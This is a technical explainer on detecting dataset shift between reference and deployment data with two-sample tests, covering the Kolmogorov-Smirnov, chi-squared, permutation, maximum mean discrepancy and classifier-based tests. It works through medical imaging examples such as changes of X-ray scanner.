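# Detecting dataset shift with two-sample statistical tests

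## What is dataset shift, and what does a two-sample test decide?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build and check a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. The earlier data form the reference sample, drawn from a distribution P, and the later data form the deployment sample, drawn from a distribution Q. Papers also call these "source" and "target", and many call dataset shift "drift". A model's published accuracy describes its behaviour on P and may not hold if Q differs. The people running the model often can't check this quickly, because correct labels for new cases arrive months later or never. A two-sample test, which can work without labels, uses the two samples to decide whether to reject the hypothesis that both came from the same distribution.

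A change of X-ray equipment at a hospital is a typical case of dataset shift. Drozdov, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Glasgow hospitals to judge whether a feeding tube sits safely in the stomach. Its performance fell on X-rays from a different manufacturer's machines. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on archived British scans. It would have recalled for further tests 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic model. In a live trial in 2023, with a threshold set on scans from 2016, the system flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women at two screening services, where the first human reader flagged 3.8%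 and 5.3%. The team reset the threshold after about two weeks. A simple count of recalls reveals a shift of that size, so a formal test is more useful for shifts that such a count would miss.

### Hypotheses, p-values and the two errors

The null hypothesis is P = Q and the alternative is P ≠ Q. To choose between them, the user computes a test statistic, a single number that tends to grow as the two samples become less alike. One example is the difference in average brightness between old and new X-rays. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the statistic is rarely zero, and the user has to compare it with the values that chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability, calculated as if P = Q, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. It is not the probability that P = Q. The user fixes a level α in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects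 the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below α.

In the Glasgow study, the p-value was 0.41 for new X-rays of the same kind as the training images, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about four times in ten if nothing had changed. For X-rays from another manufacturer's equipment, the p-value was below 0.001. For a model trained on images from one set of hospital departments, the average p-value fell from 0.52 to 0.05 when Drozdov and colleagues switched to images from the emergency department. Whether that counts as a shift depends on the exact significance level chosen.

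A test can reject when nothing has changed. The probability of this is the false alarm rate, or type I error, and a valid test keeps it at or below α. A test can also miss a shift that is present, and its power is the probability that it detects a given shift. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, measured both on a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs. To estimate the false alarm rate, they drew pairs of samples from the reference data and counted rejections. To estimate power, they did the same with one sample drawn from a deliberately shifted population. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%, but power varied widely. Their best test, trained on 500 images, detected a shift towards poorer image quality every time, but it needed 30,000 training images to detect a shift to an all-female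 patient group 79% of the time.

A test's power is meaningful only for a specified shift and sample size. Lowering α reduces false alarms but increases missed shifts. A level of 0.05 applies to a single test, so a monitor that runs a new test every day will soon raise a false alarm unless its design accounts for the repetition.

### A whole batch against a single input

A two-sample test evaluates a batch of inputs as a whole, while anomaly detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, evaluates each input separately, usually by scoring how unlikely it is under P. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly*, an empirical comparison of shift detectors, that the shift problem reduces to anomaly detection when there is only one deployment example. With more than one, the two tasks differ, and each method misses things that the other detects.

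PadChest is a public collection of chest X-rays from two scanners, one of which produced 40% of the images and the other 60%. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, simulated a change of equipment by altering that proportion in the deployment sample. If the hospital retired one scanner altogether, every new image would still resemble thousands of reference images, so an anomaly detector would have no basis for flagging any of them, even though the distribution had changed a great deal. Koch and colleagues make the same point about changes in patient mix. Their model's sensitivity to eye disease that warrants referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, so its overall sensitivity can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if each patient is of a kind well represented in the training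 data.

Suppose the stream of chest X-rays is unchanged except that someone uploads an X-ray of a hand. A decent anomaly detector will flag it. A test that compares 1,000 new images with 1,000 old ones will not, because one image can change any proportion in the new sample by at most 0.1 percentage points, and at that sample size the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test described below needs a gap of about six percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues say explicitly that their method cannot decide whether a particular input is out of distribution. A hospital that wants to detect both dataset shift and individual anomalies therefore needs both a two-sample test and an anomaly detector.

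### Covariate, label and concept shift

Writing x for the input and y for its label, researchers usually sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution moves.

- **Covariate shift**: the distribution of x changes and the probability of each label given x stays fixed, as when a new scanner alters the look of the images without altering what a given image implies about disease.
- **Label shift**: the frequencies of the labels change and the distribution of x within each label stays fixed. Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of the share of positive COVID-19 tests as the pandemic moves through its waves.
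- **Concept shift**: the probability of y given x changes, for instance when a political event alters the sentiment that the same words on social media express.

These terms are used loosely. Drozdov and colleagues call a change of X-ray manufacturer "concept drift", though on these definitions it is more naturally a covariate shift. The distinction matters for repair, because a correction suited to label shift can do damage under covariate shift. It also matters for detection, because concept shift can leave the distribution of x unchanged, and a test that compares only inputs then rejects no more often than its false alarm rate.

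### Testing one variable: Kolmogorov-Smirnov and chi-squared

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single continuous variable, say the average brightness of each image. For every possible value z, compute the share of reference images with brightness at or below z, and the same share for the deployment images. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares over all z. With n reference and m deployment points, Wong gives the large-sample rule: reject when

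D > c(α) · √((n + m) / (nm)), where c(α) = √(−½ · ln(α/2)).

At α = 0.05, the constant c is about 1.36, so with 200 images on each side the threshold is 0.136. If 30% of the old images but 45% of the new ones fall below some brightness, D is at least 0.15 and the test rejects. With 10,000 images on each side, the threshold drops to 0.019. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and can detect a change in spread as well as in the average, but it handles only one variable at a time.

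For categories, such as the diagnoses a model predicts, the usual choice is the chi-squared test of homogeneity. Suppose a model produces the following outputs on 1,000 old and 1,000 new X-rays.

| | Normal | Pneumonia | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference count | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Deployment count | 750 | 190 | 60 |
| Expected in each row if P = Q | 775 | 170 | 55 |

The expected counts come from pooling the two rows and dividing each category's total between the samples in proportion to their sizes. The test statistic is the squared difference between observed and expected count, divided by the expected count and summed over the six cells. Here it is 7.23. If P = Q, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one, which is two in this case. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift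 in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives the thresholds for three categories as 5.99 at level 0.05 and 9.21 at level 0.01. The test therefore rejects P = Q at level 0.05 but not at 0.01 (the p-value is 0.027). The approximation needs an expected count of at least 5 in every cell; below that, Ba recommends an exact or simulated calculation.

Companies often skip the calibration and rely on the Population Stability Index, which adds up (p − q) · ln(p/q) over the categories, where p and q are a category's observed shares in the two samples. By industry convention, a value under 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba points out that these values don't correspond to a fixed false alarm rate. For ten categories, the cut-off for a 5% false alarm rate is 0.338 with 100 observations in each sample and 0.034 with 1,000. An index of 0.25 is therefore consistent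 with chance in the smaller samples but about seven times the cut-off in the larger ones.

### The permutation test

For many statistics, above all those that compare images or text in many dimensions at once, no convenient formula gives the chance distribution. A permutation test generates that distribution from the data. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used one to monitor chest X-ray classifiers:

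1. Take 200 reference images and 200 new ones and compute the statistic.
2. Pool the 400 images, deal them at random into two groups of 200, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle until there are 999 shuffled values, and count how many are at least as large as the original. Call this number b.
4. The p-value is (1 + b) / 1,000.

The procedure is valid because, if P = Q and the images are drawn independently, the 400 images are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. The tags "reference" and "deployment" are then arbitrary, so the original statistic is no more likely to rank high among the 1,000 values than any of the statistics from shuffled tags. The chance that it lands in the top 50 is at most 50 in 1,000, and landing there is what a p-value of 0.05 or less means. The extra 1 in the formula counts the real assignment of tags.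 This argument works for any statistic and needs no large-sample approximation.

A failure of exchangeability can be easy to overlook. In one mammography collection that Roschewitz and colleagues used, each examination consists of four similar images of the same woman. Shuffling single images would spread each set of four across both groups, making the shuffled groups more alike than two real samples of patients. The observed difference would then look extreme even when nothing had changed, so they shuffled whole examinations to avoid inflating the false alarm rate. Badea and colleagues had fitted their image compression to the same pool of reference images that supplied the 200 used in the test, so the old and new images were not quite exchangeable. They checked the whole pipeline by running it on pairs of unshifted samples, which is a sensible precaution for any monitor.

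### Many features at once

One way to apply a one-variable test to complex data is to reduce each input to K numbers and run K separate tests, but this raises the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features, each tested at level 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. To keep the overall false alarm rate at or below α, the Bonferroni correction declares a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which is about 0.0016 for 32 features and α = 0.05. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which here is at most K · α/K = α. The bound holds however the features depend on one another, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction.

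The correction reduces power. With 200 images in each sample, correcting for 32 features raises the KS threshold from 0.136 to 0.189. Koch and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of their feature-by-feature tests partly to the correction. A permutation test with 999 shuffles also cannot produce a p-value below 0.001, so with more than 50 features at an overall level of 0.05, it cannot reject without more shuffles. Separate tests, corrected or not, have no power against a change that affects only how the features vary together and leaves each feature's own distribution intact.

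### Reading the result

Failing to reject does not show that nothing changed. If the diagnosis table above had the same percentages but only 100 X-rays on each side instead of 1,000, the p-value would be 0.70. With 10,000 on each side, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The share of pneumonia predictions goes from 15% to 19% in all three cases. Only the amount of data differs, so a tiny p-value does not show that the change is large either.

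*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated an experiment from *Failing Loudly* that added random noise to images in the deployment sample. With noise on every image, feature-by-feature KS tests typically gave p-values below 0.05 for samples of 50 or more images. With noise on one image in ten, the median p-value was still above 0.05 at 1,000 images and fell below it only at 10,000, so a test on 1,000 images would usually have missed the corruption.

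Ba suggests deciding on the smallest shift that would matter in practice, computing the test's power against it, and treating a non-rejection as uninformative if that power is below 0.80. After a rejection, Ba recommends reporting an estimate of the shift's size with a confidence interval, alongside the p-value. Even a large, well-estimated shift may not hurt the model, because the inputs may have changed in ways that don't affect its predictions.

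## How does maximum mean discrepancy compare two samples?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs using a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. It can therefore detect a change that affects only how the features vary together, which separate tests on each feature would miss. The inputs can be images, texts or graphs, as long as a suitable kernel exists for them. Most later work builds on the version set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012).

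### Comparing many averages at once

A change in the average of x shows that a distribution has moved, and the average of x² can show a change in spread even if the centre stays the same. Gretton and colleagues start from the general theorem that P = Q exactly when every bounded continuous function has the same average under both distributions. A test could therefore search for the function whose averages on the two samples differ most. This search is useless unless the functions are restricted, because if the samples have no point in common, some continuous function equals 1 at every reference point and 0 at every deployment point, even when P = Q.

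The kernel supplies a smoother class of functions. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. With x held fixed, k(x, ·) is a bump with its peak at x. The class consists of weighted sums of such bumps, f = Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, ·), and their limits. The size of a function is defined by ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). MMD is the largest gap in averages that a function of size at most 1 can produce:

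MMD(P, Q) = max over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of (E f(X) − E f(Y)), with X drawn from P and Y from Q.

The limit on size rules out sudden jumps. With σ = 1, a function of size 1 can change by at most about 0.1 between two points that are 0.1 apart.

The largest gap can be found without searching through these functions one at a time. Averaging the bumps over a distribution P gives its mean embedding, μ_P(t) = E k(X, t), a smoothed version of P. The average of f under P equals the inner product of f with μ_P, so the gap in averages between P and Q equals the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. This is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. The best f is therefore μ_P − μ_Q rescaled to size 1, and the gap it produces is ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. MMD is thus the distance between the two mean embeddings.

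This best f is called the witness function. It tends to be positive where reference data are more common and negative where deployment data are more common. Gretton and colleagues computed it using 20,000 points for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances, so comparing only those statistics would have found no difference. The witness function was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

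### The estimate, worked by hand

Expanding the squared distance leaves only averages of the kernel:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from P and Q. For n reference points and m deployment points, the unbiased estimate is

(1 / (n(n − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1 / (m(m − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2 / (nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference points, and the second is the same for deployment points. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference point and a deployment point. If P = Q, points from different samples are on average as similar as points from the same sample, so the terms cancel except for random variation. The sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel and would push the estimate upwards. As a result,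 the estimate can be negative even though the true MMD² is always at least zero.

With σ = 1, the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). Suppose the reference sample is {0, 1} and the deployment sample is {2, 3}. The similarity between two points is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. Both within-sample averages are 0.607. The four cross pairs average (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222, so the estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.77. Before rescaling, the witness function is 0.73 at 0, 0.43 at 1, −0.43 at 2 and −0.73 at 3.

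A permutation test compares 0.77 with the values from every other way of dividing the four points into pairs.

| Split | Similarity within first pair | Similarity within second pair | Average across pairs | MMD² estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.64 |

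The reference tag can be assigned to two of the four points in six ways. Each split in the table accounts for two of these assignments, because swapping the tags leaves the estimate unchanged. Two of the six assignments reach 0.77, so the p-value is 2/6, or about 0.33, the smallest possible with two points per sample. With four points per sample, there are 70 assignments. Comparing {0, 1, 2, 3} with {4, 5, 6, 7} gives an estimate of 0.59, which only the true assignment and the one with the tags swapped reach. The p-value is then 2/70, or about 0.029, so the test rejects at level 0.05.

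Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that need no resampling and hold for any distribution, but these proved far too high. With 25 points in each group, a kernel that never exceeds 1 and α = 0.05, one version of the test detects a difference only if the estimated MMD (not squared, and with self-similarities included) exceeds 0.98. The largest possible value is 1.41. On gene-activity measurements from 25 healthy and 25 tumour samples, the test with this threshold missed the difference in every run. With a threshold from resampling the pooled data, it missed the difference in 1% of runs.

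### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions share a mean embedding. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when P = Q, and the power of the test against any fixed difference approaches 1 as both samples grow. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, and *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) adds the inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels. A linear kernel, k(x, y) = x · y, is not characteristic because its MMD depends only on the two means. A polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails.

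The guarantee does not extend to a fixed number of points. Gretton and colleagues give a construction that defeats every two-sample test in that setting. For example, Q could pick images at random, with replacement, from an archive of 10,000 images drawn from P. Q differs from P because it can produce only those 10,000 images. Yet with probability 0.61, 100 draws from Q contain no repeated image, and in that case they are an ordinary sample of 100 from P. Working out how much data MMD needs therefore requires an assumption about the kind of difference, and the kernel width largely determines which kinds are easy to detect.

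### Choosing the width

The similarity between distinct points is close to 0 when the kernel width is near zero and close to 1 when it is very large, so the estimate shrinks towards zero at both extremes. For the four points above, it is 0.77 at σ = 1 and 0.03 at σ = 10. The permuted values shrink too, so a small estimate is not a problem in itself. The test's power depends on how far the estimate for the true split exceeds the permuted values, relative to their spread.

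The most common rule, the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which is 1.5 for the four points. It needs little computation and no labels. It also leaves the permutation test valid, because shuffling the tags does not change the pooled distances. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) still describes it as a common choice. However, it has no theoretical justification, and Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, note that it performs poorly when the distributions differ at a scale far from the median distance. For example, if the data form well-separated clusters, the median may reflect the distance between clusters while the shift changes only the shape of each one.

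One remedy is to test with many kernels at once. MMDAgg, which Schrab and colleagues published in 2023, computes an MMD estimate for each kernel in a collection, typically covering a range of widths, and rejects if any estimate exceeds its own threshold. As when testing many features, the thresholds have to be stricter than for a single test. A Bonferroni correction would be stricter than necessary because neighbouring widths give highly correlated results, so MMDAgg uses resampling to find the least strict thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate at α.

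MMDAgg uses every data point in the test and doesn't require guessing the right scale. However, it takes more computation and loses some power compared with the single best kernel, which isn't known in advance. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran MMDAgg as a comparison method, with two separate sets of 1,999 resamples and a 50-step search for the correct thresholds. It also compared against MMD-FUSE, also from 2023, which merges the kernels' results into one statistic through a soft maximum and then needs only one round of permutations.

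Chatterjee and Bhattacharya instead put each kernel's MMD² estimate into a vector v, estimate the covariance matrix S of these estimates when P = Q, and use vᵀS⁻¹v as the statistic. Using S⁻¹ puts the estimates on a common scale and accounts for the correlation between them. On handwritten digits with added noise, this test could still distinguish different digits at noise levels where the single-kernel tests could not.

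**Deep kernels.** No list of widths helps much if the right notion of similarity varies from place to place. A Gaussian kernel treats a given distance the same everywhere and in every direction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, illustrate the problem with nine clusters whose centres agree under P and Q. Under P each cluster is round, while under Q each is stretched in its own way. They learn a kernel of the form

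k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y),

where φ is a neural network that turns an input into features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The constant ε lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network learns something useless.

The training objective comes from a formula for power. With n points a side, the probability of rejecting is approximately

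Φ(√n · MMD² / σ₁ − r / (√n · σ₁)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimate, and σ₁ measures how much the estimate varies when P ≠ Q. For large n the first term dominates, so Liu and colleagues train the network to maximise MMD²/σ₁. Maximising MMD² alone is a poorer goal, because it ignores the noise. Across four datasets, the deep kernel averaged a power of 0.65 when trained that way and 0.76 when trained on the ratio.

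Tuning the kernel on the same data used for the test would exaggerate the difference between the samples, and a valid permutation test would then require retraining the network after every shuffle. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. The table gives the share of tests that rejected the null hypothesis at level 0.05. For comparison, it includes a Gaussian kernel whose width was trained in the same way.

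| Comparison | Test inputs per sample | Gaussian kernel, trained width | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and computer-generated handwritten digits | 200 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Real and computer-generated handwritten digits | 400 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 1,031 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Particle collisions without and with Higgs bosons | 3,000 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Particle collisions without and with Higgs bosons | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

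The photographs are the most relevant case for a deployed model. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small labelled images, and CIFAR-10.1 is a later test set intended to be of the same kind. Image classifiers are clearly less accurate on the newer set. Its collectors suspected dataset shift, but their own test did not reject the hypothesis that the two sets have the same distribution. A test using the deep kernel usually did, after training on 1,000 images from each set. The deep kernel added little on the collision data, which have only four features.

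The main drawback of the deep kernel is that it requires splitting the data, which Chatterjee and Bhattacharya warn can reduce power when samples are small. A team with a few hundred new inputs will probably do better with aggregation, which needs no training set. The deep kernel seems the better choice when there are thousands of images and simple distances capture the shift poorly.

### Computing cost

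The full estimate computes the similarity between every pair of points. With 10,000 points in each sample, that means about 200 million similarities, and doubling the data quadruples the work. A permutation test can store these similarities and reuse them each time it shuffles the sample labels, but the storage also grows with the square of the sample size.

Gretton and colleagues offer a linear-time version. It takes two reference points and two deployment points, computes

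h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

moves on to the next four points, and averages the results. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} there is only one such group and h is 0.60, against 0.77 for the full estimate, because h skips two of the four cross pairs. With 10,000 points a side the whole calculation takes 20,000 similarities. It needs almost no memory, so it suits a data stream, and since it is a plain average of independent terms, a normal approximation can supply the threshold.

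The linear-time estimate is much noisier than the quadratic-time one. On three of four datasets, the linear-time test needed far less computation to reach the same rate of missed differences, but it needed many more points. On the fourth, recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, it saved no computation. Gretton and colleagues therefore recommend the quadratic-time test when data are scarce and the linear-time test when data are plentiful. For monitoring, the choice depends on how fast new inputs arrive.

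Random Fourier features are a compromise that still uses every point many times. A Gaussian kernel equals the average of cos(ω · (x − y)) over frequencies ω drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each direction. The procedure draws D frequencies once and replaces each input x with the 2D numbers cos(ωⱼ · x) and sin(ωⱼ · x), all divided by √D. The inner product of two such lists approximates k(x, y), with a standard error of at most about 0.02 for D = 1,000. MMD² is then approximately the squared distance between the average lists for the reference and deployment samples. This plug-in version includes self-similarities, which bias it upward, but a permutation test accounts for the bias.

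The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of points times D. With a million points in each sample and D = 1,000, the method computes 4 billion numbers, while the full estimate needs 2 trillion similarities. But the method loses the guarantee of a characteristic kernel, because two different distributions can have the same average cosine and sine at all D frequencies. In that case, more data won't separate them unless D grows too. The Nyström method, another shortcut, approximates the kernel from a small subset of the data points. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) combines it with a permutation threshold.

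### Is a fixed kernel optimal?

Theorists judge a test by the smallest difference it can reliably detect as the samples grow. They choose a measure of difference and a class of distributions, then ask how large the difference must be for some test to keep both false positives and false negatives rare in the worst case. A test is minimax optimal if it can detect differences of this size, up to a constant factor.

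The smallest difference an MMD test can detect depends on how the difference is measured. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, report a result that Kim and Schrab proved the same year. If the difference is measured by MMD itself, the smallest detectable difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of points, so four times as much data halves it. The ordinary MMD test achieves this rate, and no other test can improve on it.

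A fixed kernel is not optimal for some other measures, including the L² distance, which is the square root of the integrated squared difference between the two densities. *Spectral regularized kernel two-sample tests* (2024) had already shown the same for the Hellinger distance, another standard measure of the gap between distributions. The reason is that the difference between two densities can be broken into waves of different frequencies, and a smooth kernel gives the rapid waves very little weight. Frequency here means how rapidly the density difference rises and falls as x changes, not fine detail inside an image. For a one-dimensional Gaussian kernel, the weight at frequency ω is proportional to exp(−σ²ω²/2). With σ = 1, a wave of frequency 5 contributes about 1/160,000 as much to MMD² as an equally tall wave of frequency 1. P and Q can therefore be far apart in L² while their MMD is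 tiny.

Researchers have found two repairs. The first is to shrink the width as the sample grows. At σ = 0.2, the wave of frequency 5 gets 61% as much weight as the slowest waves. The best width is proportional to N^(−2/(4s + d)), where N is the sample size, d is the number of dimensions and s describes how smooth the difference between the densities is. In one dimension, with ten times as much data, the best width is about 60% smaller if s = 1 and about 40% smaller if s = 2. Nobody knows s in practice, which gives a theoretical reason for testing many widths, as MMDAgg does.

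The second repair, spectral regularisation, keeps the kernel and changes the weights. It breaks the difference into components suited to the kernel and the data, then divides each component's weight by roughly that weight plus a small constant λ, so components with weights well above λ count almost equally. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur prove that for kernels such as the Laplace and Matérn, a fixed width with a shrinking λ achieves the optimal L² rate for smooth differences, under a condition that holds, for example, when the data are bounded. For the Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall off much faster, their proof still requires the width to shrink. They also construct a test that aggregates over widths and values of λ. It does not require s as an input and comes within a very slowly growing factor of the optimal rate.

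These theorems concern worst cases and rates, so they can't be used to predict which test will perform best on 500 X-rays. A fixed characteristic kernel still detects any given difference with enough data. But if the difference consists of rapid waves in the density, it may need far more data than a kernel with a smaller width.

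## How can a classifier serve as a test for shift?

A classifier two-sample test trains a model to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs, then checks whether it beats chance on held-out inputs. If P = Q, an input carries no information about which sample it came from, so no classifier can beat chance in the long run. The user doesn't have to choose a kernel, because the classifier learns from the data which differences to use. Jerome Friedman proposed a test of this kind in 2003. Later work mostly starts from the version in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016).

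### From accuracy to a p-value

With 1,000 reference X-rays and 1,000 new ones, the procedure is:

1. Label every reference image 0 and every new image 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set, here of 1,000 images each.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an image has label 1.
4. On the test set, predict 1 whenever that probability exceeds 1/2, and compute the share of correct predictions.
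5. Compare this accuracy with what chance would produce.

The labels only record which sample an image belongs to, so the test needs no diagnoses.

If P = Q, every prediction on the test set has an even chance of being right, whatever the classifier has learned. The number of correct predictions on N test images then follows a binomial(N, 1/2) distribution, so the accuracy has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√N), which is 1.6 percentage points for N = 1,000. At level 0.05, the test rejects if the classifier gets at least 527 of those 1,000 images right. With 100,000 test images, an accuracy of 50.3% is enough to reject, so a classifier can detect a shift even if it is barely better than chance at telling which distribution a single image came from.

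Accuracy also measures the size of the shift. Suppose a hospital retires the scanner that produced 40% of its reference images. The best classifier labels images from the retired scanner "reference" and all others "deployment". It classifies every deployment image correctly but only 40% of the reference images, so its accuracy is 70%. No classifier can do better, because images from the remaining scanner look the same in both samples. In general, with equal sample sizes, if a classifier's true accuracy is a, the inputs it labels "deployment" make up a larger share of Q than of P, and the difference is 2a − 1. In this example, the difference is 40 percentage points.

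To check the false alarm rate, Lopez-Paz and Oquab drew both samples from the same normal distribution, with 25 to 10,000 points in each. At level 0.05, the rate stayed within 5%, apart from random variation over 100 repetitions. They then used a small neural network (one hidden layer of 20 units) to compare groups of papers from a machine-learning conference at level 0.01. With 138 to 394 papers for testing, the network's power was 1.00 for all five pairs of topics, such as Bayesian inference and deep learning. The power of quadratic-time MMD ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, and that of linear-time MMD from 0.24 to 0.97. When both samples contained Bayesian papers, the classifier test rejected 0.2% of the time.

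The tests had to distinguish photographs of happy, neutral and surprised faces from photographs of afraid, angry and disgusted ones. The classifier test had a power of 0.997, compared with 1.00 for quadratic-time MMD and 0.58 for linear-time MMD. The two groups of expressions contrast strongly, so these results are weak evidence of how well the tests detect subtle shifts.

### The price of a separate test set

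A flexible classifier can memorise its training data. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point, so it is always right on its own training data, where every point is closest to itself. Even when P = Q, that accuracy would look like overwhelming evidence of a shift when compared with the binomial distribution. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, call this reuse of training data "double dipping" and avoid it by scoring only inputs that the classifier did not train on.

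Splitting the data reduces the test's power because each point can be used only for training or for testing. More training data raises the classifier's accuracy, while more test data narrows the range of accuracies that chance can produce. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, proved that an even split is best for a linear classifier with equal sample sizes. By their formula, training on 80% of the data and testing on 20% would require 25% more data than an even split for the same power.

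The result also depends on randomness in training. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) separates the variance of the accuracy into two parts. One comes from the finite test set and is at most 1/(4N), and the other comes from training data sampling, initialisation and optimisation. The paper reports the mean and standard deviation over repeated training runs. Picking the most favourable run and using its p-value without correction would raise the false alarm rate.

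Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data. The user divides the data into K folds, trains K classifiers that each leave out one fold, scores each fold with the classifier that left it out, and averages the results. Every point then serves for both training and testing. But the K training sets overlap, so the scores depend on one another. Chen and Lei prove that a normal approximation still gives a valid threshold if training is stable, meaning that replacing one training point changes the classifier's scores by slightly less than the order of 1/√n. Methods based on sample averages usually meet this condition easily, since one point moves them by about 1/n. Stability is harder to establish for a large neural network.

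A permutation test can also set the threshold, and Kim and colleagues compare two ways to run one. The first shuffles only the test labels, which takes little computation because the trained classifier stays the same. The second shuffles all the labels and retrains the classifier after each shuffle. This takes hundreds of training runs, but it uses the data more efficiently to set the threshold and may give more power. Both methods keep the false alarm rate at or below α at any sample size.

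If the classifier is retrained after every shuffle, it can even be scored on its own training data, because the shuffled runs overstate accuracy just as much when P = Q. The test still never rejects with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which scores 100% after every shuffle. In simulations with 200 points per sample in 200 dimensions, Kim and colleagues found that a separate test set gave slightly more power. Reusing the training data tended to work better in low dimensions.

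### What right-or-wrong scoring discards

Accuracy counts a deployment image with a predicted probability of 0.51 the same as one with 0.99. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022) point out in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* that it also takes few distinct values in small samples. With 20 test points, 14 or more correct answers occur by chance 5.8% of the time, so a test at level 0.05 must set its threshold at 15. This lowers the actual false alarm rate to 2.1% and reduces the test's power.

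The cut-off at 1/2 can weaken the test more than the rounding does. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) illustrates this with two normal distributions whose means are half a standard deviation apart. The best boundary lies midway between the means and gives an accuracy of 60%. Moving it two standard deviations to one side makes the classifier give nearly every point the same label, and accuracy drops to 51%, even though the classifier still ranks the points in the same order.

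The area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on this ranking. It is the probability that a random deployment point gets a higher score than a random reference point, so it equals 1/2 if P = Q. In the example it stays at 0.64 wherever the boundary lies. Bansal and colleagues build their tests on the rank of each deployment score among the reference scores, and found that moving the boundary did not reduce the tests' power. Chen and Lei also use the AUC, and derive a lower confidence bound on how far the best possible AUC exceeds 1/2. With this bound, a user can test whether the shift exceeds a chosen tolerance instead of whether P and Q are exactly equal.

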